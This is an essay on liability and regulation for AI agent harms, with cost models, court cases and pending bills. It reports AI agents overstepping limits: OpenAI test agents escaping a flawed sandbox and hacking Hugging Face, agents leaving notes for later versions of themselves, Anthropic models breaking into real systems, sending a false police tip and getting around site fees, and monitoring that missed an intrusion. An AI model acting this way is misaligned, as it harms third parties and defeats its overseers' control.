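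Suppose the kitchen button costs each household $5 a year, including the software and the inconvenience. Without the button, the agent causes a $60,000 fire in one household in 5,000 each year, an expected loss of $12 per household. With it, the risk falls to one in 50,000 and the expected loss to $1.20. The button prevents $10.80 of expected harm for $5, so the alternative design is reasonable and the agent without it is defective. If the button cost $15, more than the harm it prevents, the family would probably lose its case.

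This is close to the Hand formula, applied to the product instead of the developer's conduct. Courts often call liability for defective products strict, but in a design case they still have to estimate risks and costs, the same difficulty Shavell finds in negligence. Victims benefit because the developer's efforts matter less than in negligence. A company that tested its agent for months and honestly thought it safe can still have sold a defective design.

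California, where several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters, makes the victim's task easier. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 California Supreme Court decision, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. If the product passes that test but the victim shows that its design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The developer, which has the figures, would therefore have to justify leaving out the button.

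### Why a rival's interlock is strong evidence

Without a rival product, the family would have to pay an expert to design a safer agent on paper, and the developer's engineers would say it could never work. If a rival already sells an interlock, the family avoids most of this difficulty, because the product proves that a developer could build the feature at the time, gives an idea of the price, and shows that customers will accept the inconvenience. People injured by table saws have made a similar argument about a competitor's blade brake.

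The developer could still reply that the rival's agent does less, or that its interlock might not have stopped this particular fire. The effect on usefulness could decide the case. CaMeL's rules, for example, made an agent almost half as useful in one set of tests, so a developer could reasonably deny that CaMeL was a practical alternative. A developer would have more trouble defending an invoice agent without a list of approved accounts, because such a list costs little and delays only the first payment to each supplier.

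If no rival sells an interlock, the developer may argue that it followed normal industry practice. American courts take such practice seriously but don't treat it as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs unseaworthy, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

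A developer's own later improvements are less useful to victims. Neither federal nor California courts admit them as proof of negligence, and federal courts also don't admit them as proof of defective design, because admitting them could discourage repairs. The strict controls OpenAI imposed after the July break-in are therefore poor evidence that it was careless before. The same controls at another company before July would be much better evidence, because these rules generally don't cover what other companies do.

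### Whether an agent is a product

The family can use the design-defect test only if the agent is a product, and American courts haven't settled whether software is one. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had become seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product, though it suggested in passing that faulty software might be one. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial was not a product under that state's law.

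The leading case on a modern AI system is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on the company's app. She sued in Florida, alleging among other things that the app had no proper age checks. In May 2025, federal trial judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

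That distinction favours people who sue over missing interlocks. A command to an oven or a bank is an action, not an idea, and a missing confirmation step is part of the software's design. But a single trial judge made the ruling early in the case, and other courts don't have to follow it. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling and no jury decided whether the design was defective.

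Lawyers have responded by claiming both strict product liability and negligence. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a wrongful death case filed in San Francisco, alleges defective design under each. If the court decides that the software is not a product, the negligence claim can continue.

### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle the question by passing the AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley that would define AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim. The family in the oven case then wouldn't have to depend on how its state's courts treat software. The bill's design claim uses the reasonable alternative design test, so a rival's interlock would be important evidence in every state.

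The bill the senators introduced in September 2025 also counts financial injury as harm, which would remove one of the furniture maker's main obstacles. It would restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability and let states keep stronger protections. Congress has not passed the bill. Even if it did, victims would have to prove that the alternative design was reasonable, so arguing over design would still be expensive.

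### The suits over OpenAI's agents

The cases about the July break-in at Hugging Face concern missing safeguards, but the main cases aren't product liability cases. American design-defect law generally deals with products that a company has sold or distributed, and OpenAI never released the prototype that drove the attack. The European directive wouldn't apply either, because Hugging Face is a company and OpenAI had not placed the prototype on the EU market.

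Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the first of these suits on 29 September 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law and points out that OpenAI ran its tests without its usual hacking filters. LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission, but doesn't ask for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

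LASST's demand is limited because of the law it is suing under. The anti-hacking law lets the owner of a computer sue for its losses, including the cost of checking what an intruder changed, but the owner here, Hugging Face, is not a party to the case. LASST relies instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties sue over a business practice that breaks some other law but doesn't let them collect damages. To sue, they must have lost money or property themselves. LASST argues that it meets this requirement because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023.

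Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system, such as OpenAI, cannot defend itself by saying that the system "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST still has to prove that OpenAI *knowingly* entered Hugging Face's computers or caused the entry, which is difficult when no human gave the order. LASST could point to the staff who saw forbidden internet access in late May, but that would show only that OpenAI knew agents sometimes escape, not that it knew they would attack a particular company.

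Prosecutors and regulators have been looking for evidence of what OpenAI knew. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which a group of states sent in August, demands all material on earlier intrusions by OpenAI's models and on notes that models had apparently left for later versions of themselves. These records could matter more than the details of the July attack, because a company that knew about earlier intrusions will find it hard to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

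A second private suit under the Unfair Competition Law covers more of the industry. The consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their complaint, dated 12 November, lists incidents such as an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). They want a court order against the companies, not compensation.

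California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during tests from models it knew could carry out cyberattacks, ran those models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", and ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped. Only the second allegation, about the sandbox, concerns an interlock. Better monitoring would have warned someone but would not have blocked the attack by itself.

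Bonta relies on two legal theories. One is again the Unfair Competition Law, which also covers misleading statements. He argues that OpenAI deceived the public by promising secure tests and constant oversight. The other is *public nuisance*, an older theory that concerns interference with rights a whole community shares and that states have used against polluters. The nuisance he alleges is the danger that unsafe experiments pose to everyone's computers. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused the state of singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

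That reply resembles the tug owners' defence in *The T.J. Hooper*, and it may well be true. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. In a negligence case, a court could accept that this was normal practice and still find it unreasonable. Bonta hasn't brought a negligence claim, but a court deciding whether the practice was unfair may consider similar arguments.

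The penalties could be small or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, as well as restitution and the surrender of profits. OpenAI has told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during tests, 27 of which it had made public. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would come to at most $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted each customer who saw a misleading promise as a violation, the total could be thousands of times higher.

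The order California wants could affect design more than the penalties would. If the state wins, a judge could decide which safeguards OpenAI must have before it runs such tests again. That would be close to a mandate, although it would apply to one company and come after the harm. At the beginning of December, all three cases were at an early stage, with no reported ruling on whether OpenAI or any other developer is liable. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

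### The invoice agent in both systems

The furniture maker might expect to do better in the United States, because American product liability law doesn't exclude companies. It would also have good evidence, since a rival sells an agent that pays only approved accounts and the $40,000 went to an account nobody had approved.

But most states have an *economic loss rule*, which generally prevents the buyer of a faulty product from using accident law to recover purely financial losses. The US Supreme Court adopted such a rule for maritime cases in 1986, reasoning that business customers can protect themselves through their contracts. Third parties often face a similar barrier. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by local businesses that had lost income because of a huge gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage.

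The furniture maker would therefore have to rely on its contract. If the developer had promised that the agent would pay only approved accounts, the claim would be simple. But software contracts commonly promise much less and limit what a customer can recover. If the agent costs $200 a month and the contract limits compensation to a year's fees, the furniture maker could recover at most $2,400, or 6% of its loss. The developer in the bookkeeping example would not have fitted a payment cap to avoid paying such a small share.

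The table compares the likely results for several accidents that an interlock could have prevented. It leaves out claims under contracts and data protection law.

| Accident | EU directive | American accident law |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent pays $40,000 to a fraudster | No claim: the victim is a company and the loss is purely financial | Usually no claim, because of the economic loss rule |
| Invoice agent deletes the company's order records | No claim: business data | Uncertain, partly because courts disagree on whether data is property |
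| Invoice agent sends out a self-employed supplier's bank details | No claim for the leak itself | Difficult if the supplier's loss is purely financial |
| Household agent deletes family photographs that have no backup | Good claim | Uncertain, and the compensation may be small |
| Household agent starts a fire | Good claim | Good claim in negligence, and in product liability if the agent is a product |

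A developer that looked only at these rules would add the kitchen button long before it added a list of approved bank accounts. Pressure to add the payment check would have to come from elsewhere, such as a customer large enough to negotiate a better contract.

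## The case for using both

A law could require the payment check and leave liability to cover whatever the requirement misses. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) argues that how much to rely on each depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company that causes harm can pay for it, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

### How agents score on Shavell's tests

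Developers usually know more about their agents than a regulator could, which favours liability. In the findings of a model product liability bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) describes the largest developers as having "functionally exclusive access" to design choices, training data, test results and control mechanisms. But some dangers are obvious to everyone. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) gives the example of driving fast near a school. Letting software send any sum to an unknown account may be another. A regulator that received incident reports from every company might also notice a weakness that each developer had seen only once.

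Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A large developer can repay $40,000 or even $10 million, but a start-up that sells an invoice agent built on someone else's model may have few assets. Economists call a company *judgment-proof* if it can't pay in full for the harm it may cause, which is true of every developer if the disaster is large enough.

The likelihood of a lawsuit is the test that most clearly favours a mandate, because many of the harms agents do are unlikely to lead to one. Some losses, such as a $31 carton of eggs, are too small to sue over, and the law often bars claims for purely financial loss. Victims who do sue may sue a company other than the developer. ARI recounts how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible, which gave the airline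 a reason to want a better chatbot but put no direct pressure on whoever had built it.

Liability is generally cheaper to administer than inspection, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors also have to check products that will never hurt anyone. Agents change within months, so inspectors would have to check them repeatedly. The advantage is smaller for simple interlocks, because testing a payment check with a few dozen forged requests costs less than a trial over whether the check was a reasonable alternative design.

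On these results, a regulator has a good case for requiring a few interlocks whose value is obvious, especially from companies that can't pay damages, but a weak one for prescribing how a developer should train or test its model.

### Why liability lowers the best minimum

Shavell's model shows what happens when a company has to meet a required minimum and also pay for harm. As before, *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident and *h* the harm. The model adds *q*, the chance that a victim sues, and *y*, the company's assets. A company that faces only liability chooses the *x* that minimises

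*x* + *p(x)* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If victims sometimes don't sue, or the harm exceeds the assets, the company takes too little care. But a company that could do more harm still takes more care than a safer one, up to the point where the harm exceeds its assets.

A regulator can enforce a standard even if a company has no money, but in the model it knows only how risk varies across the industry, not how dangerous each company is. It therefore has to set one standard for all companies. The best single standard suits a company of average risk, so safer companies spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones spend too little.

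When the law uses both, each company takes the required level of care or the level that liability makes worthwhile, whichever is higher. Liability may lead the more dangerous companies to exceed the minimum, so the regulator can set it for the safer ones alone. The best minimum is therefore lower than it would be without liability.

In Shavell's example, each company could do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If regulation is the only control, the best minimum standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care. If companies can also be held liable, have $80,000 in assets, and are sued by victims 90% of the time, the best minimum falls to $70 and affects only companies that could do less than about $13,000 of harm. If assets are $70,000 and the chance of suit is 65%, the best minimum is $76. If assets are $60,000 and the chance of suit is 50%, it returns to $86.12, and liability adds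 nothing to regulation because it is too weak to make any company spend more than the minimum.

So using both tools works better than using either alone when liability is imperfect but still has some effect. If every company could pay and every victim sued, liability alone would be best. Under present law, the developer will probably owe little or nothing for the furniture maker's $40,000, so liability has little effect in that case. On Shavell's reasoning, a legislature that wanted to protect business customers from bad payments would have to rely on a mandate or change liability law first.

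In the model, every company also has the same assets and the same chance of being sued. In the AI industry, a start-up whose agent handles large sums could be among the companies that do no more than the minimum, so a low minimum is riskier there than in the model.

### Three developers

The designs from the earlier bookkeeping example show how this works when developers have different assets. Design A has no safety features, B has instructions and monitoring, and C has a payment cap and a second approval. Suppose three developers sell invoice agents. The first risks a $10 million fraud and can pay for any harm. The second risks the same fraud but has only $1 million. The third can also pay for any harm, but its customers are small, so it risks only a $1 million fraud. The table gives each developer's design and that design's total cost to society, including care and expected harm.

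| Developer | Liability alone | Law requires C | Law requires at least B and keeps liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay, risks $10 million | C: $290,000 | C: $290,000 | C: $290,000 |
| Has $1 million, risks $10 million | A: $500,000 | C: $290,000 | B: $300,000 |
| Can pay, risks $1 million | A: $50,000 | C: $254,000 | B: $120,000 |
| Total | $840,000 | $834,000 | $710,000 |

Under liability alone, the developer with $1 million can lose no more than that. It therefore chooses design A, which exposes it to only $50,000 in expected damages, over design B, which would cost it $120,000 in care and damages. Its customers' clients bear most of the expected harm. Requiring C solves that problem but costs far more than it saves for the low-risk developer. Requiring B wastes much less, and liability still leads the developer that can pay damages to choose C.

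Most of the saving here comes from the minimum. Requiring B without any liability would cost $720,000, and keeping liability lowers that by only $10,000 because C is only slightly better than B. Liability is worth more when developers can invent something better. If the developer that can pay thinks of confirming changed bank accounts through contact details already on file, the $200,000 design described earlier, the total falls to $620,000.

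In this small industry, B is the best uniform rule with or without liability, but liability can lower the best minimum in a larger industry. Suppose fourteen developers risk $10 million each and one risks $1 million. Without liability, requiring C costs $4.314 million and requiring B costs $4.32 million, so the regulator should require C. If thirteen of the fourteen expect to pay for the harm they do, they will choose C even if it isn't required. The regulator can then lower the minimum to B, which reduces the total cost to $4.19 million.

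A minimum can also cost more than it saves. Requiring B saves $200,000 on the developer with few assets but wastes $70,000 on each low-risk developer. With three low-risk developers instead of one, the minimum costs society $950,000 in total, compared with $940,000 for liability alone.

A regulator could avoid most of that waste by limiting the rule to agents that can move large sums. Shavell's regulator can't tell how much harm each company might do, but it can fairly easily check how much an agent can pay out. If the rule exempted the three low-risk developers, the total would be $740,000. A developer could also qualify for the exemption by capping its agent's payments, which would also make the agent safer. Exemptions are harder to define for private data, because the damage from a leak depends on whose data it is and who gets it.

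### When nobody knows what counts as careful

Shavell's model uses strict liability. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) studies negligence when companies can't predict the standard a court will apply. Companies may then take too little care or too much. A required minimum level of care can correct the shortfall, and the best minimum is again lower than it would be without liability.

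Suppose the developer that can pay for a $10 million fraud thinks a court would find design A negligent only 20% of the time and design B 10%. It expects to pay $100,000 in damages with A, and $120,000 in care and damages with B. It therefore chooses A, which costs society $500,000. Requiring B saves society $200,000, even though this developer can pay the damages.

Uncertainty can also lead to too much care. For a developer that risks $9 million, B is the best design, with a total cost of $280,000 compared with $286,000 for C. But if the developer expects a court to rule against B 90% of the time and C only 5%, B will cost it $262,000 and C about $252,000, so it buys C to protect itself in court. A minimum doesn't help with this, because the developer needs some assurance that B is enough.

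*Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) shows that assurance from a regulator can be valuable even when regulators make mistakes. In the paper's model, society gains more from a company's activity than the company earns. Some companies are safe without extra precautions, but courts sometimes mistake them for dangerous ones, and fear of this keeps some of them out of the market. A regulator that decides in advance which designs are safe can bring these companies into the market by limiting what they might have to pay.

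How far to limit approved companies' liability depends on whether the activity's benefits exceed its expected harm when a dangerous company takes no precautions. Suppose an invoice agent brings $300,000 of benefits. If it risks a $5 million fraud, design A causes $250,000 of expected harm. Society still gains if the regulator approves A by mistake, so under the model, approved companies should be completely protected from liability. If the agent risks a $10 million fraud, the expected harm is $500,000, and approved companies should still owe reduced damages, high enough to keep some of the dangerous ones out of the market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that complete protection may suit vaccines and other medicines but not aircraft.

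The argument is strongest for agents whose benefits go largely to people who don't pay for them, such as open models. It also has a major limitation for interlocks. In the model behind the argument, a company either takes the precaution or doesn't, and nobody can invent a better one, so the model can't show how legal protection affects design beyond the requirement.

### Should compliance be a defence?

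Obeying a safety rule generally doesn't protect a company from liability, as Shavell notes, but there are exceptions. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked accident claims against its maker. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court refused to give a drug maker the same protection. Congress could choose either approach for AI agents, or something in between.

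The choice affects whether developers go beyond the minimum. Suppose the law requires design B or something at least as safe. The table shows what each design would cost a developer that risks $10 million, counting its spending on care and the damages it expects to pay.

| Effect of meeting the minimum | Design B | Confirmation of changed accounts | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full defence: no damages | $100,000 | $120,000 | $250,000 |
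| Partial defence: half damages | $200,000 | $160,000 | $270,000 |
| No defence: full damages | $300,000 | $200,000 | $290,000 |

With a full defence, the developer stops at B. The confirmation step would cost it another $20,000 and prevent $120,000 of expected harm, but the developer would get none of that saving. It adds the step if it owes half the damages, and would do so for any share of at least a sixth. Partial damages are less likely to prompt expensive improvements. As before, moving from B to C pays only for a developer that owes nearly all the damages.

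A partial defence can give compliant companies some relief from liability while preserving their incentive to make cheap improvements. A full defence makes sense only if the regulator's minimum is, and remains, about as good as any affordable design. That is hard to achieve for agents, which can gain new tools several times a year. The Institute for Law & AI wants developers to ask what would make their systems safe, "not just what boxes they have to check" to satisfy a prosecutor.

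A full defence could also protect a company whose interlock doesn't work. ARI points out that when OpenAI's Operator agent bought the $31 eggs, OpenAI had already built in a safeguard meant to stop purchases without the user's permission. If the law required a confirmation step and excused every company that had one, the customer would have had no claim even though the step failed. A better rule would make the defence depend on whether the step worked in the case before the court.

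Developers can reasonably object to having no defence at all. A regulator might approve a developer's payment check, a fraudster might find a way around it, and a jury that knows how the fraud happened might then decide that the developer was careless. The objection is good under negligence, where the verdict contradicts the regulator, but weaker under strict liability, because an order to pay doesn't imply that the developer did anything wrong.

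The type of defence could therefore depend on the type of liability. Under strict liability, compliance would make no difference. Under negligence, a court could presume that a compliant developer took reasonable care, and the victim could overcome the presumption by showing that the developer knew, or should have known, of a danger the rule missed. Without "should have known", a developer could keep its protection by not looking for dangers. The presumption could also apply only to the danger the rule was written to prevent. A developer with an approved payment check would then have some protection if its agent made a bad payment, but none if the agent emailed a supplier's bank details to a stranger.

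### Protection for certified developers

Some proposals offer legal protection as a reward for accepting safety rules voluntarily. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that apply. A certified developer would be protected from accident claims over its customers' misuse of its models.

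Certification would give developers only a partial defence. If a criminal used a certified developer's agent to steal from a bank, the bank could not recover its losses from the developer. It could still recover them if an honest customer's agent broke into the bank without being asked to. The developer would therefore still have a reason to prevent its agents' own mistakes, but the certifier would have to make sure that the developer also blocked dangerous requests. A certifier that depends on developers' fees may be reluctant to demand much, so the arrangement relies heavily on government oversight.

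The developer with $1 million in the earlier example probably wouldn't apply for voluntary certification. Protection from liability is worth little to a company that can't pay anyway, and a minimum is most needed for companies like this. Certification is more attractive to large developers, which have something to lose. Customers or insurers could insist on it, but only if they bear enough of the risk to care.

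The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill, would use certification differently. The Federal Trade Commission would approve independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents, and those companies would have to build in controls that let users grant or withdraw permission, CyberScoop reports. The bill comes closer to mandating interlocks than most American proposals do. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists liability as an open question, including who pays when an agent exceeds its permissions through a software error or obeys a hidden instruction. A court could treat a certified permission control as strong evidence of care or as no evidence at all, so the bill would not remove the uncertainty that worried Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson.

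### The Hawley-Murphy bill

The AI Agent Accountability Act, the hacking bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy, ties liability to safeguards. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, it would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack and failed to set up reasonable safeguards against hacking. A deployer would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

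The bill's standard for developers is lower than the "reckless" design standard Hawley spoke of at the September hearing. If the bill had been law in July, OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing that its agents could hack, since it was running the test to measure how well they hacked. The dispute would have been over whether a sandbox with an exploitable flaw, and no hacking filters, was a reasonable safeguard. It would have been much easier for a prosecutor to argue that this safeguard was unreasonable than that OpenAI knowingly entered Hugging Face's computers.

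Under this bill, a developer with reasonable safeguards owes nothing. This works like a full compliance defence, except that no rule defines which safeguards are reasonable. Developers might therefore do too little because they expect to win in court, or too much because they fear prison. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by publishing minimum safeguards for tests of hacking skill, such as blocked internet access and an automatic shutdown if an agent finds a way online, while leaving courts free to demand more.

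Murphy wants executives to face possible prison terms, 葉 reports. Unlike damages, prison deters the head of a company with no assets as well as the head of a rich one. But "should have known" is a low threshold for a crime. Developers run hacking tests partly to find out how dangerous their models are, and some might run fewer if a mistake could lead to prosecution. The bill also covers only hacking, so it wouldn't apply to an invoice agent that pays a fraudster through the customer's own bank account.

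### The SAFE AI Act draft

The proposal closest to Shavell's combination is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act). It is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet government safety standards, and let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a dangerous model. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

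The evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which would cover a research prototype like the one in the July break-in. The liability rule would help outsiders such as Hugging Face, or a supplier whose details leak from a customer's agent. The furniture maker is a customer, so it would probably still have to rely on its contract.

The draft's minimum applies to *frontier* developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. In the three-developer example, the minimum was most useful for a company that couldn't pay for the harm it caused. Frontier developers are the most able to pay for ordinary accidents, so the case for regulating them rests on disasters too large for any company to pay for and on harms that nobody can trace. A start-up that builds an invoice agent on a frontier model would benefit from any safety training the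 standards required, but the draft wouldn't make the start-up add a payment check.

The sponsors would let states go further. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in the announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A state could therefore require payment checks or adopt strict liability of its own. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that an earlier Senate draft also combined a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, but would have overridden state AI laws. If such an override extended to state accident law, a developer that met the federal standard could have an almost complete defence.

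Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the draft's biggest problem. Liability can start sooner because nobody has to write technical standards first. The AI LEAD Act would apply to any suit filed from the day it became law, even if the harm happened earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. The law would come too late to influence the original design of an agent already on the market, but it would give the developer an immediate reason to add a missing interlock in the next update.

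## Whether developers would in fact pay

The economic case for liability assumes that a developer pays for the harm its agent does. In the earlier bookkeeping example, a developer that expected to pay for the whole $10 million fraud chose design C. The table shows what each design costs a developer that expects to pay less, counting both care and expected damages. The last column shows the later idea of confirming every changed bank account.

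| Share of the harm the developer expects to pay | A: no safety features | B: instructions and monitoring | C: payment cap and second approval | Confirmation of changed accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $500,000 | $300,000 | $290,000 | $200,000 |
| Half | $250,000 | $200,000 | $270,000 | $160,000 |
| A quarter | $125,000 | $150,000 | $260,000 | $140,000 |

If a developer choosing among A, B and C expects to pay only half the time, it drops the interlock and sells B. If it expects to pay less than a third of the time, it sells A. The confirmation step remains the cheapest option until the developer expects to pay for less than about 29% of the harm. That step is also an interlock if the software holds the payment until the confirmation arrives. Weak liability can therefore still lead developers to add interlocks, but only cheap ones.

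Before a developer pays, someone has to notice the harm, trace it to the developer and win a case, and the developer has to have the money. If each of these four conditions independently held 90% of the time, the developer would pay 66% of the time. Design C needs the developer to pay about 94% of the time, which would require each condition to hold more than 98% of the time.

### Harm that stays hidden

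Anthropic took more than two months to notice that its agent had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. On 18 July, Anthropic was having a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a site that collects information about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form suggesting that it might know something about a case. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the Philadelphia police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police hadn't known about the tip because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

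The police called the delay "unacceptable", while Anthropic described the effects of this and the other incidents it disclosed on 9 October as minimal. Both descriptions seem fair. Even if a detective had spent a week on the tip, the city might have recovered nothing, because American courts often refuse to let cities claim the ordinary cost of police work. In other incidents, agents got around a website's requirement for a token or a fee, and the owner of such a site might never notice one missing payment.

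A more serious incident stayed hidden for longer. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system during a test of its hacking skills. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of such tests and reported three other intrusions in July, but found the January one only after widening the search. Anthropic missed it at first despite having the transcripts, and the victim of an intrusion usually has only its own server records.

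After the October review, Anthropic turned off Claude's internet access in all internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. Fear of having to pay damages probably played little part in this strict interlock, since few of the affected organisations had a loss worth claiming. Anthropic was more likely concerned about its reputation or the government's reaction.

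Stronger liability could make voluntary disclosures like these rarer. If a developer has to pay for every harm that becomes known, and the victims don't know about an incident, they may bring a claim only if the developer reports it.

### Harm with more than one possible cause

Even when a victim discovers the harm, several companies may have contributed to it. The intrusions that Anthropic reported in July followed a misunderstanding with an outside company that helped run the tests. The test environments were connected to the internet, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). One fictional target shared its name with a real organisation. Anthropic had also left out the safeguards it uses in its public products, which it said would have blocked the behaviour. A court could reasonably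 blame Anthropic, the testing company or both.

The victim's position is worse if it can't tell whose agent caused the harm. American courts normally require proof that a particular defendant more likely than not caused it. Suppose an agent from one of three developers leaks a supplier's bank details, and each developer is equally likely to be responsible. The probability for each is one in three, so the supplier loses against all of them, and each developer expects to pay nothing.

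### Intent and contracts

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of hacking sue, but generally only if the intrusion was intentional. In the July cases, Anthropic's staff intended to test their models on a fictional target. The models intended to break in, to the extent that a model can intend anything, but courts have not settled whether that counts as intent or whether it would make the company liable. Weil's Rhode Island bill contains a presumption about an agent's state of mind that would deal with the first question. Without such a rule, a victim has to rely mainly on negligence, and the economic loss rule may then prevent it from recovering what it spent investigating and repairing its systems.

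A contract can also shift a loss that the law places on the developer to someone else. Suppose the invoice agent leaks a supplier's bank details, thieves take $30,000, and a court orders the developer to pay. The supplier never agreed to the developer's terms, so those terms can't block its claim. But if the furniture maker had promised to reimburse the developer for claims arising from its use of the agent, the developer could recover the $30,000 from the furniture maker.

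This doesn't make the design worse if the customer notices the clause and can judge how often the agent leaks data, because the customer will then pay more for a safer agent. A large bank might notice the clause and judge the risk, or refuse to sign. The furniture maker probably wouldn't, and it can only narrow the agent's permissions, not redesign the agent.

### Companies that can't pay

Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company with few assets takes too little care and does too much of whatever is dangerous, because it can't lose more than it owns. In the bookkeeping example, a developer under strict liability needs assets of about $9.4 million before design C is the cheapest of the three designs for it. Under negligence it needs only $7.5 million, because a developer that fits C isn't liable. Under either rule, a developer with less than about $3.3 million sells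 design A.

Shavell also showed that such a company has too little reason to buy insurance. With $1 million in assets and design A, its expected loss without insurance is $50,000. Fully insuring against the $10 million fraud would cost at least $500,000, and most of the benefit would go to the victims.

Character.AI, the company Megan Garcia sued after her son's death, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had between $50 million and $100 million in assets, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company told the court that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had contributed to its shortage of cash.

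Character.AI's operating costs seem to have contributed much more to its bankruptcy than the lawsuits did. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million in a month. From January to August 2026, computing and staff together cost about $9.5 million a month. The company would have lost money even if nobody had sued. The lawsuits added legal costs and may have discouraged investors, but these figures don't show the size of either effect. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that liability ruins AI companies.

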